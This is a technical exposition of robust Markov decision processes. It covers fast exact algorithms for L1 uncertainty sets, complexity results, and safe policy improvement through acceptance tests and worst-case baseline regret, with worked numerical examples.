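One pass through the list is enough because the lowest expected value is a convex function of the budget, so each additional unit of budget reduces that value by no more than the previous unit did.

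For the weights (1, 1, 4), the complete path is:

| Budget used | Distribution | Expected value | Next move | Reduction per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.2 | best to middle | 3 |
| 1.0 | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 3.2 | middle to worst, with refund | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 1.2 | middle to worst | 0.8 |
| 4.0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | none | – |

In the second row, the middle state holds 0.5 more than its nominal probability. Each unit of probability moved from it to the worst state uses 4 units of budget but frees 1, so reducing the return by 4 uses a net 3 units.

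Checking every donor-receiver pair takes time quadratic in |S|. Ho and colleagues found this about as fast as a general solver and sometimes slower. They save time by ruling out some receivers. A state never receives probability if another state has a lower value and no higher weight. With equal weights, only the lowest-value state can receive probability, and the method reduces to the sorting procedure. If the weights take c different values, at most c states can receive probability, and the time for one state-action pair is O(c|S| log(c|S|)). When all the weights differ, the worst case is still roughly quadratic in |S|.

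Zhong and Ye reduce this to O(|S| log |S|) for any weights by replacing the budget with a penalty λ per unit of budget used. Each unit of probability in state i then either stays there or moves to the state j with the lowest V(j) + λ(w(i) + w(j)). The correct λ is the one at which these moves use exactly the budget. In the example with a budget of 0.4, λ is 3. Moving from the best state to the middle then gives 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, the same as staying. The worst-case value is 6.2 − 3 × 0.4 = 5.0, as before.

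### Bisection for s-rectangular sets

In an s-rectangular set, nature divides one budget κ among all the actions in a state. Let q_a(ψ) be the lowest value of action a when nature spends ψ on it. The homotopy method computes this whole curve for each action. The update is then

max_{π(·|s)} min_ψ Σ_a π(a|s) q_a(ψ_a), subject to Σ_a ψ_a ≤ κ

Because each curve is convex, swapping the maximum and minimum doesn't change the result. Nature then allocates its budget first, and the decision-maker responds with the action that is then best. To keep the outcome at or below some level u, nature must bring every action's return to u or below. Ho and colleagues therefore look for the lowest u that nature can achieve within its budget.

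For example, suppose two actions earn no immediate reward and there is no discounting. Action A has the nominal distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over states worth 10, 4 and 0, and action B always leads to the state worth 4. With equal weights of 1, A is worth 6.2 − 5ψ until the best state's probability reaches zero, and B is worth 4 − 2ψ. Nature has a total budget of 1.

| Level u | Budget needed for A | Budget needed for B | Total | Affordable? |
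|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | yes |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 | no |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.79 | yes |
| 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | yes, exactly |

Bisection tests the midpoint of the remaining interval and discards the half that cannot contain the answer, which is 3.2 in this example. The best policy chooses each action that nature has pushed down to this level with probability inversely proportional to the slope of its curve, which gives 2/7 for A and 5/7 for B. A unit of budget then lowers the expected return by the same amount whichever action nature uses it on. Always taking A would guarantee only 1.2, and always taking B only 2.0.

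This version of bisection can find the exact solution because the curves are piecewise linear, whereas ordinary bisection stops at a chosen precision. It searches over the points where the linear pieces meet until every curve is linear within the remaining interval, then solves a linear equation. For unweighted sets, updating one state takes O(|S||A| log(|S||A|)) time, compared with O(|S||A|) for an ordinary update.

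### Measured speed-ups

Ho and colleagues compared their methods with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. On random problems and inventory problems with 50 to 400 states, the homotopy method was about 1,000 times faster for unweighted sets and about 100 times faster for weighted ones. These ratios hardly changed with the number of states. Weights slowed the method much more on the random problems than on the inventory problems, because randomly drawn weights left many possible receivers.

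For s-rectangular sets, bisection was generally 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than Gurobi, and the speedup grew with problem size. On the random problems with 200 states and 200 actions, bisection was 49,000 times faster. It still took about 10 times as long as an ordinary update.

The table gives the times in milliseconds for 100 updates of three standard control problems, using unweighted sets with a radius of 0.5.

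| Problem | States, actions | Ordinary MDP | Gurobi, (s,a)-rectangular | Homotopy | Gurobi, s-rectangular | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 702, 2 | 5.64 | 21,389 | 26.8 | 23,302 | 113 |
| Pendulum | 800, 50 | 40.5 | 81,753 | 80.8 | 51,110 | 275 |
| Mountain car | 145, 3 | 5.67 | 13,234 | 12.2 | 11,191 | 47.8 |

The homotopy method is 800 to 1,100 times faster than Gurobi here, in line with the other tests, but bisection is only about 190 to 230 times faster. Both still take at most 0.3 seconds, compared with 11 seconds or more for Gurobi. The linear programs are smaller in these tests because the problems have few actions and each action leads to few possible next states. These problems are probably a better guide to a sparse practical problem than the random problems are.

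### Evaluating policies only as well as necessary

Value iteration repeats the robust Bellman update. With γ = 0.99, it can take 459 updates to reduce the error by a factor of 100. Policy iteration usually needs fewer rounds. Each round evaluates the current policy, then uses the result to choose the action with the highest worst-case value in every state.

Evaluating a policy in a robust MDP is itself an optimisation problem, because it requires finding the worst model for that policy. For a fixed policy π and an (s,a)-rectangular set, this problem is an ordinary MDP in which nature is the only decision-maker. In each state s, nature chooses a distribution from U(s,π(s)) to minimise the return. An evaluation step takes less computation than a full robust update because it covers only one action per state. But solving nature's problem exactly in every round wastes computation on policies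 that the next round will replace.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann proposed partial policy iteration in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Their method computes the current policy's worst-case value function only to within a tolerance, which it tightens each round. It then selects the next policy with an exact robust update, computed by the homotopy or bisection method.

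A short calculation shows why this still converges. Let the gap be the largest difference, over all states, between the best possible worst-case value and that of the current policy. With exact evaluation, each round reduces the gap to at most γ times its previous size. If the evaluation is wrong by up to ε, the improvement step can choose an inferior action, but only one whose value is within 2γε of the best. Making such a mistake at every future step costs at most 2γε/(1−γ), so

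new gap ≤ γ × old gap + 2γε/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, the last term is 18ε. A fixed tolerance could leave a permanent gap of up to 180ε. If the tolerance shrinks by a constant factor each round, the gap converges to zero geometrically. In experiments, the combined methods were up to four orders of magnitude faster than a leading linear programming solver, for both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets.

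For safe policy improvement, an approximate solution can still give a valid guarantee. If value iteration starts with the lowest possible value, −R_max/(1−γ), in every state, the values never decrease with each update and never exceed the solution of the robust Bellman equation. At any point, the policy that takes the best action according to the current values has a worst-case return of at least the current value V(s₀), so stopping early weakens the guarantee but keeps it valid.

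### Other sets and other methods

A φ-divergence measures the difference between two distributions by applying a convex function φ to the ratio of their probabilities. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/P̂(s′)). In the three-state example, a Kullback–Leibler set with a radius of about 0.12 gives the same worst-case value as the L1 ball, 4.2, but the worst distribution is roughly (0.28, 0.35, 0.37). All three probabilities change, so moving probability from one donor to one receiver at a time no longer finds the worst case. The set also has a drawback when P̂ comes directly from observed frequencies. It excludes every model with an unobserved transition, because the divergence is infinite whenever p gives probability to a next state missing from the data.

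*Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) reduces the s-rectangular update for many such sets to a sequence of projections. Each projection finds, among the distributions whose expected value is at most a given level, the one closest to the nominal distribution. This plays the same role as computing the budget needed to reach u in the bisection method. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also uses projections and shows how solving them approximately yields approximate robust updates.

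First-order methods use gradients to update the policy and the estimate of the worst-case transition probabilities in small steps, instead of solving each minimisation fully. Grand-Clément and Kroer (2021) alternate these steps with approximate value iteration for uncertainty sets based on the Euclidean distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Another approach replaces the worst case with a penalty, or regulariser. For an unweighted L1 ball, the penalty is the allowance derived earlier, e(s,a)/2 times the range of V. This is exact if the best next state has a probability of at least e(s,a)/2. In the three-state example with a radius of 1.2, the penalty gives an expected value of 0.2 instead of the correct 0.8, because it ignores that probabilities cannot be negative. Research from 2021 shows a similar equivalence between s-rectangular robust MDPs and "twice regularised" MDPs, in which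 the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The resulting updates take little more computation than ordinary ones. Reward-adjusted MDPs also subtract a penalty, but theirs depends only on the visit count and not on how much the next-state values differ.

### Which problems have efficient exact algorithms

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, including the digits of the probabilities and rewards. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on quantities such as the numbers of states and actions, not on the digits. Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time for any discount factor. In 2011 Ye proved that policy iteration solves them in strongly polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed.

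Extending this to robust MDPs is difficult because the usual linear program multiplies transition probabilities by values. In an ordinary MDP the probabilities are known numbers, but in a robust MDP both are variables. Ho and colleagues cited a 2013 paper on two-player stochastic games for a polynomial bound, and a later paper on L∞ sets did the same. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the later paper's bound does not follow. Each player in the 2013 games has a finite list of actions, so translating a robust MDP into such a game requires one action for each corner of the uncertainty set. An L∞ ball over 20 next states can have 184,756 corners.

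They then proved directly that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets with a fixed discount factor. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) extended the result to L1 sets in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*. They also showed that, for any compact (s,a)-rectangular set, the number of policy updates is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions if another algorithm evaluates each policy exactly.

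The bound on the number of policy updates comes from eliminating actions one by one. An action's loss is the amount by which its worst-case value falls short of the best action's, assuming optimal play afterwards. If the largest loss among the current policy's actions is g, the policy's gap is at least g and at most g/(1−γ). Each update multiplies the gap by at most γ, so the gap is below g/2 after T updates, where T is the smallest whole number with γ^T < (1−γ)/2. From then on, the policy cannot use the action whose loss was g. At least one action per state has no loss, so with M state-action pairs there are at most (M − |S|)T updates. For the grid with γ = 0.95, T is 72 and the limit is 5,400 updates. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 39,600.

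Zhong and Ye combine this argument with bounds on the number of operations each evaluation takes. For L1 and L∞ sets with a fixed discount factor, the total is O((M − |S| + 1)(|S|⁴ + M|S|)). Ignoring constant factors, this is about 30 million operations for the grid. For weighted L1 sets and Wasserstein sets, which measure how far probability has to move between states, |S|⁷ replaces |S|⁴ and the figure rises to about 460 billion. These are worst-case limits, and the approximate calculations timed earlier took far less work. Zhong and Ye also construct a single linear program whose solutions give the exact robust value and all optimal policies. Its constraints encode the successive rounds of policy iteration. Their paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

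All these results assume a fixed discount factor because T grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which can be exponential in the number of digits of γ. If γ is written with k nines after the decimal point, 1/(1−γ) is 10^k. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, show that an algorithm with running time polynomial in the input length, including the digits of γ, would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

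| Problem | Discount factor | Status of exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | part of the input | polynomial |
| Ordinary MDP | fixed | strongly polynomial |
| (s,a)-rectangular: L1, weighted L1, L∞ or Wasserstein | fixed | strongly polynomial |
| (s,a)-rectangular: any set defined by linear constraints | fixed | polynomial |
| (s,a)-rectangular: any set defined by linear constraints | part of the input | threshold problem in NP; a polynomial algorithm would solve parity games |
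| s-rectangular: any set defined by linear constraints | part of the input | threshold problem in PSPACE |

The threshold problem is to decide whether some policy has a worst-case return of at least a given number. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Zhong and Ye also show that a strongly polynomial algorithm for every set in the fourth row would yield one for linear programming in general. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm is another famous open problem.

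Exact worst-case returns are harder to compute for curved uncertainty sets. For Lp balls with a whole number p greater than 1, including the Euclidean ball, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return meets a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of p-th roots with a whole number. Researchers have studied the square-root case since 1976 without finding a polynomial-time algorithm. Value iteration can still approximate the return.

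For s-rectangular sets, the optimal value and policy can be irrational even when all the constraints are linear and the inputs are rational. Zhong and Ye give an example with three states and γ = 1/2, in which the optimal value is 2 − √2 and the only optimal policy takes one action with probability √2 − 1. No linear program with rational coefficients can represent this solution exactly.

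## Why the best worst-case return can fall below the baseline

Solving a robust MDP gives the policy with the highest worst-case return, but that policy can still do worse than the baseline in the real environment. An organisation can guard against this by testing the new policy against the baseline before deploying it. But the standard test is so strict that it also rejects policies certain to be better.

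### Choosing a certain 1 over a likely 2

Suppose a policy chooses once between two actions. The first always returns 1. The second, which the baseline takes, succeeds with probability 2/3, returning 3 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the baseline's true return is 2. The log contains only three trials of the second action, two of them successful. For two possible outcomes and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 2.72/√N, or 1.57 after three trials. This bound allows any success probability from 0 to 1, and therefore any baseline return from 0 to 3.

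The robust MDP's solution is the known action, because its worst-case return is 1 and the other action's is 0. The new policy does return at least 1, as guaranteed, but the organisation now earns 1 instead of the 2 it earned under the baseline.

More data on the baseline's action would prevent this. If two thirds of the trials continue to succeed, the action's lowest plausible return rises above 1 by the eighteenth trial, and the robust MDP then selects that action.

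*ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why the log may contain little about the policy already in use. The log may be short, or it may come from a different policy. For example, if an organisation changed its policy last month, its log mostly describes the old one.

An uncertainty set larger than necessary has the same effect as missing data. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) varied the degree of pessimism in methods that use neural networks for continuous control tasks. A method that maximised a pessimistic estimate of the return beat the policy that collected the data only within a narrow range of degrees of pessimism. In one task, a method pessimistic about the difference in return between the learned policy and the data-collecting policy beat the latter as the degree of pessimism varied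 over three orders of magnitude. This is indirect evidence about finite MDPs, but the difficulty is similar, because the right degree of pessimism is hard to find without trying policies in the real environment.

### How much the choice can cost

There is a simple limit to this loss. Let π_R be the policy with the highest worst-case return, and suppose that U contains P*. Then

J(π_R, P*) ≥ min_{P ∈ U} J(π_R, P) ≥ min_{P ∈ U} J(π_B, P)

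The first inequality holds because P* is one of the models in U. The second holds because no policy, including the baseline, has a higher worst-case return than π_R. Subtracting both ends from the baseline's true return gives

J(π_B, P*) − J(π_R, P*) ≤ J(π_B, P*) − min_{P ∈ U} J(π_B, P)

The loss is therefore at most the baseline's true return minus its worst-case return. In the example, this limit is 2 − 0 = 2 and the actual loss is 1. If the known action returned only 0.01, π_R would still choose it and the loss would be 1.99, so no much smaller limit holds in general. If every model in U gives the baseline the same return, the limit is zero and π_R is safe without any test.

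Petrik and colleagues prove a bound that shows which data make the gap small:

J(π_B, P*) − min_{P ∈ U} J(π_B, P) ≤ 2γR_max/(1−γ)² · Σ_{s,a} d_B(s,a) e(s,a)

Here d_B(s,a) is the share of discounted time the baseline spends at (s,a) in the real environment. P* and the worst model are each within e(s,a) of P̂, so they are within 2e(s,a) of each other. No value exceeds R_max/(1−γ) in size, so swapping one model for the other at a single step changes the expected next value by at most 2e(s,a)R_max/(1−γ). Discounting this change by γ and adding up the effects over all future steps gives the bound's remaining factor of γ/(1−γ).

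Only the state-action pairs that the baseline visits contribute to the sum, in proportion to how often it visits them. The guarantee for the nominal optimum has the same constant but depends on the largest error at any pair. If the baseline visits its pairs equally often, the new bound needs about as much data at each of them as that guarantee does. But in the 25-state grid, a deterministic baseline uses only 25 of the 100 pairs. The organisation doesn't have to rely on this crude bound, because it can use dynamic programming to compute the baseline's lowest and highest returns over U directly.

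When the baseline collects the log, most of the data is where the weights are largest. If the baseline uses K pairs and the log contains n transitions divided in proportion to d_B, the weighted average error in the grid is at most 7.06·√(K/n), so four times as much data halves this bound. With a log from another policy, the error may not keep shrinking as data is added. If the baseline spends 10% of its time at a pair that is missing from the log, this pair alone adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the average, however long the log is.

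The proof of the loss limit works for any comparison policy, not just the baseline. If the comparison policy is the truly best one, π_R is close to optimal whenever the log covers what that policy does. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) describes the same advantage for pessimistic methods in general, whose guarantees depend on how well the data cover a comparison policy rather than the whole state-action space.

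### Testing the policy before deploying it

To make the robust policy safe, Petrik and colleagues add an acceptance test. The complete algorithm is as follows:

1. Construct the uncertainty set U from P̂ and e(s,a).
2. Solve the robust MDP to find the policy π_R and its worst-case return.
3. Compute the baseline's highest return over U. This uses the same dynamic programming, except that nature follows the baseline's actions and picks the best model instead of the worst.
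4. Deploy π_R if min_{P ∈ U} J(π_R, P) > max_{P ∈ U} J(π_B, P). Otherwise keep π_B.

If the new policy passes and U contains P*, then

J(π_B, P*) ≤ max_{P ∈ U} J(π_B, P) < min_{P ∈ U} J(π_R, P) ≤ J(π_R, P*)

and the new policy is better than the baseline. If it fails, the algorithm returns the baseline, which is safe by definition. The result is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that U contains P*.

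In the example with the known action, the test compares 1 with 3 and keeps the baseline, which avoids the loss. Testing other candidates would not help, because π_R has the highest worst-case return, so no policy can pass if π_R fails.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the return of the algorithm's policy can fall below the best possible return. This shortfall is never larger than the baseline's, and it is also at most 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times the sum of two weighted average errors, one for the best policy and one for the baseline. The algorithm therefore comes close to the optimum when there is enough data on the state-action pairs that these two policies visit, but the amount required can be very large even when the improvement is obvious.

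### A certain gain that the test rejects

Petrik and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which two policies differ only in their first action. The baseline's action earns 0 and the other earns 1. Both actions lead to the same state, where the policies behave identically. The return from that state is uncertain and, after discounting, is either +10 or −10.

| | Shared state worth +10 | Shared state worth −10 |
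|---|---|---|
| Better policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The better policy earns 1 more than the baseline under every model. Solving the robust MDP selects it because its worst-case return is −9, while the baseline's is −10. But the acceptance test compares −9 with the baseline's highest return, +10, and rejects the policy. This comparison assumes that the same state is worth −10 for one policy and +10 for the other, which is impossible.

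Even if the better first action earned 15, the policy's lowest return would be 5, still below +10. The test rejects any guaranteed gain up to 20, the full difference between the two outcomes. This difference can be any size, so the test can make the algorithm miss an arbitrarily large improvement.

Data on the shared state eventually solve the problem, but slowly. If both of its outcomes have a substantial probability, an error bound of e allows the probability of the good outcome to change by e/2, which changes the expected return by 10e. The better policy's lowest return is then 10e below its nominal return, and the baseline's highest return is 10e above its own. The gain of 1 passes the test only if 20e < 1, so e must be below 0.05. With the bound of 2.72/√N, this takes 2,952 visits, or about 295,000 if the outcomes were worth +100 and −100, even though these visits provide no information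 about which policy is better.

The baseline would also fail this test against itself, because its lowest return is −10 and its highest is +10. The algorithm uses a strict inequality, so no baseline can pass against itself. If a tie were enough, a baseline would pass only if its return were the same in every model in U. Failing does no harm here, since the algorithm keeps the baseline anyway. To pass, a new policy must raise the worst-case return by more than the width of the baseline's range, which is 20 in this example. The increase here is only 1.

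For any policy π, the quantity in the test satisfies

min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P) − max_{P ∈ U} J(π_B, P) ≤ min_{P ∈ U} [ J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) ]

The left side lets nature choose a separate model for each policy, while the right side, the negative of the worst-case baseline regret, uses the same model for both. In the example, the left side is −19 and the right side is 1.

The test also applies to the policy as a whole, so the algorithm deploys either all of a new policy or none of it, even if the policy contains well-supported improvements in some states and doubtful changes in others. Petrik and colleagues consider this a major limitation when the amount of data varies from state to state. In their grid experiment with few samples, the robust algorithm did clearly worse than a method that could keep the baseline's action in uncertain states.

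### Replacing the baseline's highest return

An earlier version of the algorithm, in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), uses a less strict test. It accepts π_R if π_R's worst-case return exceeds the baseline's true return, J(π_B, P*). The paper assumes that the organisation knows this return, because the baseline generated the log and the log is often large enough to estimate it.

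In the ±10 example, this removes half of the error allowance. If the estimated probability is correct, the better policy passes once 10e < 1, which takes 738 visits instead of 2,952. But if the organisation knows the baseline's return, it can work out the probability of the good outcome, and so knows that the other policy earns 1 more. The algorithm doesn't use this, because U still contains models that contradict the known return. Excluding them would help, but in a larger problem the transition probabilities at different states would then depend on each other, and U would generally no longer be rectangular.

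*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a similar test without estimating transition probabilities. The user chooses a failure probability δ and a floor that the return must reach. The method uses one fifth of the logged trajectories to find a single candidate policy, and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's return. If the bound reaches the floor, the method outputs the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. Keeping the test data separate matters because each additional policy tested on the same data adds another chance of a wrong acceptance.

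The lower bound comes from importance sampling, which reweights the logged returns to estimate what another policy would have earned. If the baseline collected the data, a trajectory's weight is the product of π(a|s)/π_B(a|s) over its steps, so trajectories that are more likely under the new policy than under the baseline count for more. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound. A concentration inequality needs no further assumptions but gives a very conservative bound, while Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data, give tighter but approximate bounds.

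On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the method never changed the policy when it used the concentration inequality with 50 trajectories, but it produced a safe improvement with 900. When it ran repeatedly and collected new data, it needed as few as 50 trajectories with the bootstrap. It wrongly accepted a policy in less than 0.6% of cases, although its limit was 5%, and never did so in a gridworld or a digital marketing problem.

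Petrik and colleagues cite the work of Thomas and colleagues as an example of the standard approach, which requires the new policy's lowest return to exceed the baseline's highest. In their experiments, however, Thomas and colleagues use a single estimate of the initial policy's return as the floor, with no allowance for error. This makes the test easier to pass but weakens the comparison with the baseline. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, a policy that is 0.1 worse than the baseline can pass without violating the guarantee.

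Importance sampling does not solve the problem of the shared state either. Suppose the baseline in the ±10 example takes the better first action in 10% of episodes and the two outcomes are equally likely. Trajectories with the better action then get a weight of 10, and all others get a weight of 0. Always taking the better action would earn 0.9 more than the baseline, but the t-test would typically need about 7,000 test trajectories to confirm this improvement. The model-based test would need 3,644, because every trajectory helps to estimate what happens in the shared state, whatever the first action was.

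Repeating the test also raises the risk of accepting a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the limit after ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses repeated tests like this to update a driving policy. It adopts a candidate if a bootstrap lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated return, and then compares the next candidate with the newly adopted policy. After a wrong acceptance, later candidates may face a lower standard.

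### When an absolute floor is the right goal

Worst-case return is still the right objective for an organisation that needs its return to stay above a fixed level. Suppose that, in the first example, any return below 0.8 would bankrupt the organisation. The known action guarantees 1, while the data are consistent with the baseline returning 0. A promise to do no worse than the baseline is of little use, since the baseline might lead to bankruptcy. The organisation should compare the new policy's worst-case return with 0.8, regardless of the baseline's highest return. The method of Thomas and colleagues allows this comparison directly, because the user can choose any floor.

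Xie and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether maximising the worst-case return is better in general than minimising the worst-case regret. Each is optimal by definition for the guarantee it provides, so the organisation has to choose which guarantee it wants.

They also prove that no policy has a higher return than π_R under every model in U. Such a policy would also have a higher worst-case return, but π_R was chosen to have the highest. So even when π_R does worse than the baseline in reality, it does at least as well under some model in U. In the first example, it does so whenever the baseline's action succeeds with a probability of at most one third, and the loss of 1 comes from guarding against that possibility.

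An absolute floor is also useful if there is no meaningful baseline. In robotics, as Xie and colleagues note, the data often come from activities other than the target task, so the policy that collected them can't be used to judge acceptable performance on that task. A baseline that exists but was never written down can still be used. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, consider dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management, where people supervise the data collection and their exact policy is unknown. They estimate this policy from the log, use the estimate in baseline bootstrapping and prove a safety guarantee relative to the true baseline. In their experiments, this performed almost as well as knowing the baseline. An organisation that doesn't know its exact baseline can therefore still ask for an improvement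 on current practice, and needs an absolute floor only if current practice may not be good enough.

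## Worst-case regret against the baseline

The acceptance test can reject a certain gain because it compares the new policy's return in one model with the baseline's return in another. Petrik and colleagues propose an objective that always compares the two policies under the same model:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} [ J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) ]

The worst model is now the one in which the new policy gains least over the baseline. The expression in brackets is the negative of the baseline regret, so the solution, π_S, minimizes the worst-case baseline regret. The optimal value of the objective is the guaranteed improvement, which is the largest gain over the baseline that a single policy can achieve in every plausible model. In the ±10 example, the guaranteed improvement is 1 and π_S is the better policy.

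### Why the solution is safe

The method needs no acceptance test, because safety follows from the objective in two lines:

J(π_S, P*) − J(π_B, P*) ≥ min_{P ∈ U} [ J(π_S, P) − J(π_B, P) ]

≥ min_{P ∈ U} [ J(π_B, P) − J(π_B, P) ] = 0

The first inequality holds because P* is one of the models in U. The second holds because π_S has the highest minimum of all the candidate policies, which include the baseline.

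The proof has three premises. The true model must lie in U, which the error bound e(s,a) ensures with probability at least 1 − δ. The organisation must know its baseline to compute J(π_B, P) for a given model. Finally, the baseline must belong to the class of policies the method optimises over. Petrik and colleagues assume a deterministic baseline and allow randomised policies, so this last premise holds in their setting.

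The best policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline can be negative if the baseline randomises and the organisation considers only deterministic policies. Suppose the baseline chooses with equal probability between an action that always returns 1 and an action that returns somewhere between 0 and 2. If the second action returns 2, always taking the first earns 0.5 less than the baseline. If it returns 0, always taking the second earns 0.5 less. The best deterministic policy therefore has a worst-case improvement of −0.5, and the organisation should keep its baseline.

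The proof does not require the baseline to have generated the log. The earlier example offered a choice between an action with a known return of 1 and the baseline's barely tested action. The known action could earn 2 less than the baseline, so the new objective keeps the baseline, unlike the robust MDP. Even with no data, when U contains every possible model, π_S is at least as good as the baseline in each of them.

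Safety also does not require an exact solution. Any policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every model in U is safe, even if another policy has a larger guaranteed improvement. This condition is hard to verify because finding the worst model for a given policy is already NP-hard.

### How shared uncertainty cancels

The benefit of using the same model depends on how much the two policies rely on the same uncertain quantities. Suppose that a state is worth v per unit of discounted visits, where v is somewhere between 0 and 10. The new policy visits the state with a discounted weight of 0.3 and the baseline with a weight of 0.7. The state then contributes

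0.3v − 0.7v = −0.4v

to the difference between their returns. The worst case is v = 10, which gives −4. Bounding the returns separately sets v = 0 for the new policy and v = 10 for the baseline, which gives 0 − 7 = −7.

| New policy's weight | Baseline's weight | Worst difference, same model | Worst difference, separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −4 | −7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −3 |
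| 0 | 0.7 | −7 | −7 |

When the weights are equal, the uncertainty cancels completely, as in the ±10 example. In the last row, the new policy avoids the state altogether, so nothing cancels and the two calculations agree. In general, the range of possible differences is proportional to the difference between the weights if both policies are evaluated in the same model, and to the sum of the weights if each is evaluated in its own.

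This calculation treats the visit weights as fixed. In most MDPs, they depend on the unknown transition probabilities, which affect both how often each policy reaches a state and what the state is worth. This makes the cancellation harder to compute, but the worst difference under a shared model is never lower than the difference from separate bounds.

The objective can also keep the baseline in some states and change it in others, which the acceptance test cannot do. For example, suppose that two types of customer are equally common and that each episode is a single offer to one customer. The log leaves these ranges for the probability of a sale:

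| Customer type | Baseline's offer | Alternative offer | Worst change from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.5 |

The robust MDP policy switches both offers because each alternative has the higher minimum. Its worst-case return is 0.5, and the acceptance test rejects the policy because the baseline could return as much as 0.7. Minimising baseline regret switches the offer for type A only, which guarantees an improvement of 0.05. Uncertainty about type B doesn't affect this improvement because the new policy and the baseline make those customers the same offer.

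Here the organisation could have made each comparison by hand. But when decisions follow one another, changing the policy in one state affects how often it reaches all the others. Petrik and colleagues say this is why combining a learned policy with a baseline is difficult, and why they optimise the difference in return between the whole policy and the baseline.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

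In a robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, some deterministic policy always has the highest worst-case return. This may not be true when the objective is the worst-case improvement over a baseline. Petrik and colleagues give a counterexample with one uncertain action and two possible models.

The decision-maker first chooses between a known action, which returns 2, and an uncertain one. In model 1, the uncertain action leads to a second choice, between returns of 2 and 3. In model 2, it ends the episode with a return of 1. The baseline takes the uncertain action and, if it gets a second choice, takes 2. Any sensible new policy would take 3 there, so only the first choice remains to be decided.

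| Policy | Return, model 1 | Return, model 2 | Improvement, model 1 | Improvement, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain action, then 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Known action | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Even mixture of the last two | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each deterministic policy gains nothing in one of the models, so its guaranteed improvement is 0. If a policy takes the uncertain action with probability q, it gains q in model 1 and 1 − q in model 2. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 1/2, so the even mixture has a guaranteed improvement of 1/2. This also holds if U contains every model in between, where the uncertain action leads to the second choice with some probability p. The improvement is then 1 − q + p(2q − 1), which is 1/2 for every p when q = 1/2.

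Randomising helps because the baseline's return also depends on the model. The known action always returns 2, but its advantage over the baseline is 0 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. The uncertain action has the opposite pattern. Nature must choose the model before the action is drawn, and in either model one of the two actions improves on the baseline.

The mixture has a lower worst-case return (1.5) than the known action (2). An organisation whose return must never fall below 2 should take the known action, even though that action's guaranteed improvement over the baseline is 0.

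Petrik and colleagues conclude that restricting the search to deterministic policies can shrink the guaranteed improvement by an unlimited factor, since in this example it reduces a positive guarantee to zero. This matters where randomising is unacceptable, for example if a hospital must give the same treatment to every patient in the same condition. The hospital can still solve for the best deterministic policy, and the result is safe as long as its baseline is deterministic. But if the guaranteed improvement is zero, a randomised policy might still guarantee an improvement from the same data.

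### How much return the safe policy can miss

A safe policy can still be far from the best one. Let π* be the policy with the highest return under the true model, and let ē(π) be the average of e(s,a) over the pairs that π visits in the real environment, weighted by its share of discounted time at each. Petrik and colleagues prove the same limit for π_S as for the robust MDP with an acceptance test:

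J(π*, P*) − J(π_S, P*) ≤ 2γR_max/(1−γ)² · ( ē(π*) + ē(π_B) )

The shortfall is also never larger than the baseline's own shortfall, J(π*, P*) − J(π_B, P*), because π_S is safe.

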